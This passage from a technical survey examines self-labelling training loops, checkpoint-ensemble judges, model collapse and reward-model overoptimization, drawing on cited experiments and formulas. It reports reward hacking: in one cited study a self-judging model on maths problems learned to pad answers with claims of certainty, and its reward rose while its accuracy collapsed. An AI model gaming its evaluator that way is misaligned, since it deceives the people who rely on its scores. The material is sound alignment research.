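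| Newest model with unbiased anchor, w = 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Stops at 5d |

After three rounds, the anchored labeller has more bias than any of the ensembles, but it is the only one whose bias will stop growing. A three-round experiment would therefore make the ensembles look better, even though the anchored labeller is the better design for a long run.

The first checkpoint, M_0, can serve as an anchor, but it has its own bias, b_0, so the ceiling is b_0 + d/w, where w is M_0's share of the vote. In the earlier pseudocode with three members, M_0 always holds a third of the vote under equal weights, so the drift would stop at b_0 + 3d.

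Averaging slows real improvement as much as it slows drift. The calculation is the same if d is replaced with a fixed gain g in how well each new model judges. Twenty rounds with three checkpoints produce about the same gain, and the same bias, as ten rounds with the newest model alone. Averaging can't separate the gain from the error because both are differences between new versions and old ones. The slower pace leaves more rounds in which a person could notice a problem, but it requires more computation.

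An anchor made of true answers avoids this trade-off because it scores real improvements as improvements, whereas M_0 caps improvement as well as drift at g/w. That cap is consistent with the results from the frozen teachers described earlier, which kept training stable but limited how good the student became.

This result assumes that each model copies its labeller's bias exactly. If each model inherits only 90% of the bias, the drift stops at 10d even when the newest model labels alone. If preference training amplifies the bias, so that each model inherits 110%, the newest model's bias grows exponentially unless an anchor has a weight above about 9%. In the Llama study by Yuan and colleagues, the second self-labelled round lengthened answers more than twice as much as the first. This looks more like amplification than a fixed step, although two rounds are weak evidence and length is only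 an indirect sign of the judge's bias.

### Random errors can stop accumulating

Errors that point in a random direction each round behave differently from a constant bias. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied a chain of linear regression models. The first model learns from true targets, and each later one learns from the previous model's predictions for the same inputs, with fresh random noise added.

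Let E be the first model's test error. If every model learns only from its predecessor's targets, the error after n models is nE. If every model instead learns from the true targets and the targets from all past models together, the error is

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

The noise added at step i makes up 1/i of the pool at that point, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i². Over ten models, these contributions add up to 1.55E, where E is the error from one round of noise. Without this dilution, the total would be 10E.

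This result applies to labelling more directly than most work on self-training does, because the inputs never change and the past models supply only targets. The closest practical case is *ConsistRM*, which stores labels for recurring answer pairs. But the theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero. If the error is constant instead, the same formula gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is the logarithmic growth in the table. Counting all past versions equally can therefore stop random errors from building up, but it only slows the buildup of a bias.

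The age of the labels matters as well as their number. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a pool that grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the newest model. Its error grows logarithmically even when the noise is random. With a window of the last K checkpoints, the error has no fixed limit either, because the early labels drop out.

### When old labels go out of date

Keeping old versions in the labeller has a drawback if the inputs change. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses a classifier that learns from labelled examples once, then self-trains on unlabelled examples in stages to follow a gradual change.

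Their main theorem assumes that some linear classifier works well at every stage, that the proportions of the two classes stay fixed, and that examples move by at most ρ between stages. It also requires ρ to be smaller than the margin 1/R, the distance that training tries to keep between the examples and the decision boundary. If the loss starts at α_0, the loss after T stages is at most

β^(T+1) × (α_0 + sampling error), where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

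If examples move by half the margin each time, β is 4, so the bound quadruples at every stage. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss doubles every two stages, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A starting loss of 1% can then reach 50% by stage 14. Each stage multiplies the inherited error in this case, whereas the drift calculation only adds to it. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) later reached a much better bound under looser assumptions, so exponential growth is a worst case.

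They trained classifiers to identify the sitter's gender in American high-school portraits. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Training a new classifier on the first one's labels for the late photographs raised accuracy to 77%. Accuracy rose to 84% when they instead moved through the intervening years in small steps, using the newest classifier to label the photographs at each step.

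The 77% result corresponds to using M_0 as the only labeller, and it was seven points below the chain's result. An ensemble weighted towards early checkpoints could have the same weakness if good outputs stop resembling those the early checkpoints learned to grade. A generative loop has the advantage that its designer can limit how far the outputs move in each round, whereas no one could control the changes in hairstyles and photography.

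Kumar and colleagues also found that regularization, which restrains the size of a model's weights, was essential no matter how much unlabelled data they had. Without it, a new classifier can fit all the pseudo-labels by reproducing the old one. Removing regularization lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on a set of gradually rotated handwritten digits.

### Losing signal along with noise

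Repeated self-training can lose information even when the input distribution doesn't change and nobody adds a new bias. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) calculates how this happens in linear regression with more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from the previous one's predictions on fresh inputs, with no new noise.

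With fewer examples than features, a new model can recover only part of what its teacher learned. In their simplest case, the useful signal lies along one direction, in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other. Let p be the number of features, n the number of examples and τ = p/n − 1. Each fit multiplies the learned signal by s/(s + τ), so the error from lost signal after t rounds is

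B_t = r²s[1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

where r² is the strength of the signal. The error from noise follows

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr²s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

The starting value V_0 is σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the original labels. The example below uses s = 25, r² = σ² = 1, and twice as many features as examples.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
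|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Each round keeps 96% of the signal and removes about half of the noise error. Two rounds improve the model, but by the fifth it is worse than at the start. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the total error approaches 25, the error of a model that has learned nothing. Weaker patterns disappear sooner. At s = 2, a direction keeps only two-thirds of its signal per fit.

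Wu and colleagues found the same fall and rise in error when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with moderately noisy labels. With noisier labels, the improvement lasted longer. The ICML version, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, also reports the pattern in neural networks. Related theory is consistent with this pattern. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) proved that relying more on a teacher's predictions lowers variance but raises bias, and *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) found conditions under which repeated rounds reduce a classifier to random guessing.

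None of these analyses includes an ensemble of checkpoints. In the linear model, the earliest versions hold the most signal and the most noise, because the noise in later versions is partly what remains of the original noise. Averaging these early versions into the labeller should therefore slow both the loss of signal and the removal of noise, much as it slows both bias and improvement in the drift calculation.

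In the linear case, stopping at the right round is a better remedy. Wu and colleagues derive an estimate of the test error at every round from the original labelled examples alone, and prove that it becomes accurate as the dataset and the number of features grow. No equivalent estimate for language-model loops has a comparable proof.

### A guarantee of confidence

A result from early 2026 seems to contradict this pessimism. Fu and colleagues proved that iterative self-rewarding becomes stable and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, and their theorem bounds how often the final model M_T lacks confidence in its own favourite answer y*:

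P[M_T(y*|x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of examples per round, and ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. c is the lowest probability that any version assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. κ_0 is the starting model's coverage coefficient, defined earlier as an average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer.

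No correct answer appears anywhere in the formula. The theorem therefore describes sharpening, and it is compatible with unlimited drift away from the truth.

The exponential term also matters less than it seems. The minimum c covers the starting model too, so κ_0 is at most 1/c and √κ_0 is at most 1/√c. The term that shrinks over the rounds is therefore never larger than the one that stays, so all the rounds together can at most halve the bound. Taking c and γ over every round also assumes part of the conclusion, namely that no round leaves the model very unsure.

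Fu and colleagues describe the self-correction as a theoretical safeguard against collapse, but the collapse it guards against is a model becoming indecisive. The models that collapsed in majority-vote training instead became nearly certain of a useless answer.

### Models that train on their own text

Apart from any decline in the labels, the outputs can lose variety, even if nobody selects among them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare kinds of output disappear first, and eventually the model produces a narrow range of outputs that look little like the original data.

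The main cause of drift is sampling. Suppose a kind of answer makes up 0.1% of a model's output and the next model learns from 500 samples. The chance that none of the samples contains it is 61%. A model that learned the sample frequencies exactly would then never produce it again. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance goes to zero and its distance from the original data grows without limit. Errors also come from models too simple to represent the data and from training that doesn't find the best fit.

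They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. The models lost some accuracy on real text over the generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

Later generations produced more text to which the first model, M_0, assigned high probability, along with a long tail of text that M_0 would never have produced. A loop that used M_0 as a judge and scored outputs by their probability would therefore penalize the tail but reinforce the narrowing toward text that M_0 already found probable.

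Loss of variety from sampling alone can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculated that a normal distribution refitted to n samples per round loses its spread after roughly n rounds, and that the time to forget a word is about proportional to its frequency in the original text. The much faster losses in some language-model experiments may partly be an artefact of reused random seeds. *Break Step* (2026) traced a rapid loss of varied wording to programs that used the same seeds in every generation. With independent seeds, all seven affected checkpoints kept their variety, so a designer who reuses seeds to make runs repeatable could cause a collapse unrelated to the labeller. However, three other models became incoherent within three generations, and the count of distinct phrases didn't reflect this.

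Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the collapse result depends on discarding the old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, generated a new dataset of the same size from each model, and trained a fresh model each round. The loss on real stories rose when each synthetic dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when they added it to the original stories and all the earlier synthetic ones. In a control run with a fully synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the loss still rose, though more slowly.

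Keeping all the data worked less well for a model that generated faces. Error still rose, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports, citing Kazdan and colleagues, that a model trained on all the accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

In these experiments, past models supply training text. In a loop with a checkpoint ensemble, M_t writes all the new outputs and the older versions only grade them, so storing ten old checkpoints as labellers isn't the accumulation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested. If the program discards each round's outputs after training, the outputs can narrow as they do when new data replace old, whichever models do the grading. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a similar process in which each generation inherits the last one's weights, as in a checkpoint loop, and early rounds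 remove low-probability text.

### Selection narrows outputs faster

A labeller adds a second pressure, because it chooses which outputs survive. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces K outputs, someone picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next model learns from the picks. For large K, one round changes the probability of output x to

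p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x)e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under p_t)

Suppose one kind of output has a reward one point above all the others and starts at 1% of the total. Its odds multiply by 2.72 each round, so it makes up 60% after five rounds and over 99% after ten, whereas sampling loss can take hundreds of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward approaches the highest level available at the start, while the variation in reward goes to zero.

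One experiment used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and 2,500 were kept based on a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator moved towards producing only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A labeller that gives clear cases higher scores can therefore distort what a model produces, even if nobody intends it.

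Mixing in fixed reference data prevents the complete takeover. If λ is the ratio of selected outputs to reference data, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's distance from the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

measured as a KL divergence. The condition means that selected outputs must make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter when choosing among four. In the image experiment, a mix with one-third selected outputs kept the classes roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off. The reference data can be real, or they can come from the first model. Old outputs from M_0 can thus hold the loop near its starting point, which limits drift and improvement alike.

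The reward in that analysis never changes, whereas a checkpoint ensemble changes as new members join. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences follow the model. They had human users in mind, whose tastes shift towards what they see, but the rule has the same form as an averaged teacher:

w_(t+1) = (1 − β)w_t + β × (average features of the new model's outputs)

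The vector w describes the judge's preferences, and β sets how quickly the judge adapts. If the model trains only on selected outputs, each output has a possible end state in which the model produces only that output and the judge ranks it highest. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop settles into such a state if it starts close enough to it.

This holds for every β above zero. A judge that adapts slowly may take a different path, but it has the same end states, so slow averaging doesn't prevent them. Adding enough reference data replaces these end states with a single one that doesn't depend on the starting point. But the proof's constants are very conservative. When the sharpness of the judge's choices is set to 1, one step of the proof allows a single round to magnify a difference between two models by a factor of up to 139. That step alone would require selected outputs to stay below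 1% of the data.

A fixed judge avoids this circularity but imposes its own faults on the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied linear models that retrain on their own outputs after a fixed verifier has filtered them. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model reaches. With a slightly biased verifier, the model can improve at first, then level off or get worse.

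A generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real images behaved similarly. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images improved the outputs for many rounds, reaching an FID of 21.2 after 40, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all the real images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the outputs plateaued early or got worse. M_0 resembles these weaker verifiers because it was trained on no more real data than the model it would be evaluating. As the only filter, it would probably pull later versions back towards its own standards.

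A kind of output that M_t has stopped producing can return only if the old checkpoints generate some of the training outputs or the program keeps outputs from earlier rounds. Temporal Self-Rewarding reuses M_0's outputs, but mostly as the rejected half of each preference pair, so training makes them less likely.

The fixed human-labelled pairs in the earlier pseudocode are closer to the reference data in these theorems. But Ferbach et al. and Wei et al. analyse training that only makes selected outputs more probable, while DPO also makes rejected outputs less probable. No one has shown what share of fixed pairs would keep a DPO loop from narrowing.

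## How does a checkpoint ensemble compare with an external reward model?

Fixed human-labelled pairs can anchor a loop, but they cover only outputs that people have already compared. An external reward model generalises from those comparisons to score new outputs. Its scores come from outside the loop, but some are wrong, and training can exploit those errors.

To build one, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and add a layer that produces a single number, R(x, y), for prompt x and output y. Training on people's comparisons then fits the formula

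P(people prefer y_1 to y_2) = σ(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_2))

where σ is the logistic function. If y_1 scores 2 and y_2 scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer y_1 73% of the time. Engineers then usually freeze the reward model and train the language model to get high scores from it.

### When training pushes the score too far

Training a model too hard against an imperfect score eventually makes its outputs worse, which researchers call overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. The gold model labeled about 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimized outputs for a small model's score and scored the results with the gold model. The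 gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting version. The gold score followed one curve when the team kept the best of n outputs and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly exploitation erodes it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the quality of the output chosen by best-of-n peaks at about n = 150 and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

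Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

Random noise alone can't easily explain the fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed, average quality still rises with the score, though more slowly. The fall therefore requires either a different pattern of noise or systematic errors.

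These experiments used GPT-3 models, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. A loop that trains on checkpoint labels with DPO should therefore show a similar rise and fall.

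### How many labels the gain requires

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how the possible improvement depends on the number of human comparisons. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gain is at most

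s√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimization.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln M). A straight line in ln M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not. Over this range √(ln M) rises by only 40%, so additional labels bring rapidly diminishing returns.

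With no comparisons, the limit is zero. Self-training can still improve a model because the theorem assumes a starting model with no information about quality, whereas a real one has learned a lot about it from pretraining and seed data. A checkpoint ensemble can use that information but does not increase M.

### A trained judge and an untrained one

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) comes close to comparing the starting model with an external reward model in its story-writing experiments. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote two stories per prompt, a judge chose the better one, and the writer was trained on these choices with DPO. The judge was either an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size or one that the team had trained on preference labels. Using the ordinary model as the judge resembles a loop in which M_0 does all the labelling.

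The preference labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories. The gold model also compared the finished writers, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are higher for models that win more comparisons. When the judges gave immediate verdicts, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. On the usual Elo scale, a 485-point lead means winning about 94% of comparisons. But the test favours the trained judge, because the gold model both supplied that judge's training labels and graded the results.

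The outcome was different when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The extra information raised the peak of the writer with the trained judge to 803, but that writer fell to 501 by update 460, when the writer with the untrained judge stood at 542.

Accuracy on a fixed set of stories was also a poor guide to a judge's value in training. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the writers they trained reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. An engineer who picks members for a checkpoint ensemble by their accuracy on old outputs could therefore pick the wrong ones.

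Writer models also received high ratings despite losing variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of the model began with the same line.

An external judge can be larger than the model it judges, whereas earlier checkpoints are normally the same size. With the 4-billion-weight writer, replacing an immediate-verdict judge of the same size with one of 14 billion weights raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719. (Those ratings come from a different pool of models and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

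### Retraining the reward model

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's outputs change. The usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this process for four rounds with a 410-million-weight language model. In each round, they used a 7-billion-weight reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels.

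Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores or the weights of all past reward models, which closely resembles a checkpoint ensemble. But pooling the comparisons from every round and training a new reward model on all of them improved results dramatically. The pool contained fresh outside judgements from every round, which a self-labelling loop doesn't have.

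Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was most reliable, though it limited how much the model could improve. With other starting points, the model often couldn't recover from early overoptimization. Checkpoint loops usually continue from the latest version, so they may have the same problem.

### Three labellers in the same loop

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared internal and external labels in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds, with 4,000 prompts per round, using three different sources of labels. In one version, the model graded its own answers in writing. In another, it scored them by a log ratio against a reference model. In the third, an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, scored the answers.

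The fourth version was the paper's own method, SCIR, which trains the two internal scores to agree. For each pair of answers, the written prompt and the log ratio each give a probability that the first answer is better. When one probability is confident, training pulls the other towards it. DPO then uses only the pairs for which both scores favour the same answer. In the ordinary loop, the two scores disagreed on about half of all pairs, which is the rate expected by chance.

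The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. All four runs started with a length-corrected win rate between 10% and 11%.

| Labels | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, raw | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grades from the current model | 10.7% | 7.2% | 5.55 | 1,192 |
| Log ratio | 14.2% | 11.4% | 5.91 | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 15.9% | 10.7% | 5.80 | 1,291 |
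| SCIR | 24.9% | 23.9% | 6.18 | 1,941 |

The external reward model clearly beat written self-grading, whose length-corrected win rate peaked at 12.6% after one round. It led the log ratio by only 1.8 points after length correction, and trailed it on the raw win rate and on MT-Bench. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the external model did worse because it was trained on other models' outputs, but they did not test this by retraining it on Mistral's outputs.

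SCIR's nine-point lead doesn't show that internal judgements are better than external ones, because SCIR also filtered its pairs by agreement, relabelled them during training, used four judging prompts and penalized length. The external model labelled pairs without any of these improvements. A fairer test would give both labellers the same filter and length penalty. Both of SCIR's scores also came from the current model, so the result is weak evidence about votes of older checkpoints.

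### More judges or a few true answers?

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts tested whether additional judges or a small amount of ground-truth information does more to prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K school math problems. They gave an evaluator each problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

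When the current model evaluated its own outputs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the results of training on true answers. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the evaluator. Updating the labeller did help in the experiments with averaged teachers, but those teachers had to solve the problems themselves. Judging a finished solution, as the evaluators did here, may depend less on further training.

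When the team trained the self-judging model for much longer, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its solutions became full of statements that their answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator tended to agree, and the model learned to trigger this tendency. The team did not report an equally long run with the frozen copy as the only evaluator.

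They then used the mixed group of evaluators mentioned earlier, averaging the log-probabilities from four models: the current one and frozen versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. A single very low probability pulls this kind of average down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is equivalent to 0.29. The collapse therefore suggests that most of the evaluators gave "Yes" a high probability for the same empty arguments. Checkpoints from one training run have more in common than these four models, so they would probably do no better.

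Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was given the correct number before judging solutions to 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly when it was given the number for 1%. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% is about 75 answers.

The size of the rewards may explain why 1% is enough, even though the trick still works on the other 99% of prompts. For example, on an ordinary prompt the evaluator might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a false solution with the trick and 0.95 for one without it, so the trick gains only 0.04 in log-probability. When the evaluator is given the true answer, it might assign 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a false one. That difference is 6.9, more than 160 times as large, and the training method did not rescale rewards within each group. A few checked prompts could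 therefore make a phrase that the model uses everywhere less likely on all prompts.

The experiment suggests that independent information matters more than the number of judges, but it covers one task and small models. Larger evaluators might reject incorrect solutions that these models accepted. It is also easy to check a solution against a known number, but essays have no answer key. People would have to grade some of them, and noisy human grades for 1% of the essays might not work as well as exact answers for 1% of the problems.

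Rentschler and Roberts also combined the two kinds of reward on reading questions. They rewarded answers that matched the true answer, and added a reward based on the model's own judgement of whether the passage supported the answer. Adding the model's judgement raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test in which passages contradict well-known facts, but lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0% on the kinds of questions used in training.

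### Reward models that label their own training data

Self-labelling can also reduce the number of human labels needed to train an external reward model. The reward model learns from a small set of human comparisons, then from the pseudo-labels it assigns with high confidence. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) started with 15% of the human labels in several datasets. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a quarter of the labels for one model and a sixteenth for another.

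The table shows the share of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are collections of rated answers, and RewardBench is a test for reward models.

| Reward model and test | Share of labels used | Before self-labelling | After self-labelling | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 15% | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 7B, HH-RLHF | 15% | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
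| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 15% | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 25% | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 6.25% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-labelling recovered most of the benefit of the missing labels, and in two rows slightly exceeded it. Most of the gain came early. Gemma improved by only 0.3 points in its third round, and Huang, Fan and colleagues found that a second round of easy, confident pairs added little and sometimes made the model worse. They improved the model further by switching to pairs that were harder to tell apart.

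Self-labelling did not reverse a drop in Gemma's score that came from the human labels. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, where the better answer is often the shorter one, Gemma scored 50.0% before any preference training and 36.0% after training on the first human labels. It scored 35.7% after three rounds of self-labelling, and training on all the human labels produced only 37.5%.

A generative loop would probably give less favourable results than these, because here the pairs of answers already existed and did not change as the reward model improved. Huang, Fan and colleagues also trained language models against their finished reward models, and on HH-RLHF the outputs were rated better than those from supervised training, with GPT-4 as the judge. But they did not feed the new outputs back to the reward model, because reinforcement learning was too expensive.

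### A judge calibrated on a few labels

A small set of labels can also correct a judge's confidence. A judge is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right, about 80% are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, adjusted the probabilities of a 26-billion-weight judge with the formula

r = σ(a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b)

where p is the judge's original probability and r is the reward. They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and got 1.04 and −0.56. An original probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. In separate tests on fixed answers, about 100 labels were enough for good results.

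They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 updates. The judge never saw the true answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| True answers | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the true answers. Its lead over the ordinary judge could have been due to chance, even though its probabilities were about twice as close to the real success rates. Each result comes from a single run. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which developed the judge. The judge was about 15 times as large as the model it trained, so much of the benefit may have come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

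The judge's calibration did not carry over to problems that the starting model usually got wrong. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Training on these problems raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using true answers, though that gap could be due to chance. Calibration can therefore become outdated when problem difficulty changes, just as a reward model can when the outputs change.

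The same formula could calibrate the average judgement of several checkpoints, which would help a program compare confidence across prompts and discard doubtful labels. But when *a* is positive, the formula never changes which of two outputs ranks higher. If every checkpoint scores a long, false answer above a short, true one, the calibrated ensemble does too. The true answers in the GSM8K experiment had a stronger effect because they could reverse a wrong judgement.

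### Where each labeller has the advantage

None of these studies used both a vote of stored checkpoints and an external reward model in the same loop, so this comparison combines evidence from different experiments.

| | External reward model | Checkpoint ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | Human comparisons | None beyond the starting model and its seed labels |
| Keeping up with new outputs | Needs new labels and retraining | Adds new checkpoints automatically, but the oldest fall behind |
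| Main weakness to exploit | Errors on outputs unlike its training data | Errors that the checkpoints share |
| Preparation | Often thousands of comparisons, plus training | Storage for old weights |
| Work per output | One reading by a model of any size | One reading or written verdict per checkpoint |
| Limit on the result | Number and quality of labels | Judgement the model already has |

The case for an external reward model is strongest when the starting model is a poor judge. In *CREAM*, using an external reward model as the second judge helped the weaker Llama 2 but made almost no difference to Llama 3. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Mistral's written grades were about as accurate as guessing on part of RewardBench. Combining checkpoints of such a model can't add information that none of them contains.

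A checkpoint ensemble also doesn't necessarily take less computation than an external reward model. Running five 4-billion-weight checkpoints on an output takes about as much as running one 20-billion-weight reward model. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.8, close to the estimate from *CREAM*, the five are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. In the story-writing experiment, a 14-billion-weight judge brought a large gain over a 4-billion-weight one, with about three and a half times as much computation per evaluation. A team that can get a suitable larger judge would probably do better to use its computation on that than on an ensemble.

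Checkpoints make more sense when no such judge exists. A company working in a new language or a specialised technical field may have a capable model but few people who can compare its outputs. A reward model trained on general conversations could be a worse guide than the model itself, and the old checkpoints are already available. Some developers already rely on models to judge themselves. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced conventional separate reward models with grading by the model being trained, guided by written criteria. This is evidence that self-judging is practical for a strong model, though it doesn't show that adding older checkpoints would improve it.

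The choice also depends on how many human labels a team can collect. A few hundred is well below the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. With that few, the team could instead let the checkpoints label most outputs and check a random sample from each round against human judgements. The GSM8K result makes this worth trying, especially if the checked outputs are also used in training, with the human labels replacing the checkpoints' labels where they disagree. With tens of thousands of comparisons, a separate reward model is the better choice, and the old checkpoints could be used to check its labels.

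## Would earlier versions notice a harmful change in the newest one?

A loop can make a model more accurate and also change how it treats people, including which requests it refuses, how honestly it answers, and whether it is rude. Earlier checkpoints look most attractive as labellers for these changes, which accuracy scores don't measure.

The argument that M_0 would notice is that its standards never change, because its weights don't. Engineers test it before the loop begins and find that it refuses dangerous requests and doesn't deceive users. If training later makes M_t more willing to help with a scam, M_t may give such help a high grade, but M_0 will still give it a low one. Giving M_0 a fixed share of the vote would also cap steady drift of the kind calculated earlier.

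An earlier checkpoint, M_0, can detect a harmful change in the newest model only if M_0 was sound to begin with, including in ways the tests did not cover. It must be able to interpret what a more capable successor writes, and it must not share the successor's fault. The fault must also be visible in the outputs that M_0 grades, and often it isn't.

### Refusals decline during harmless-looking training

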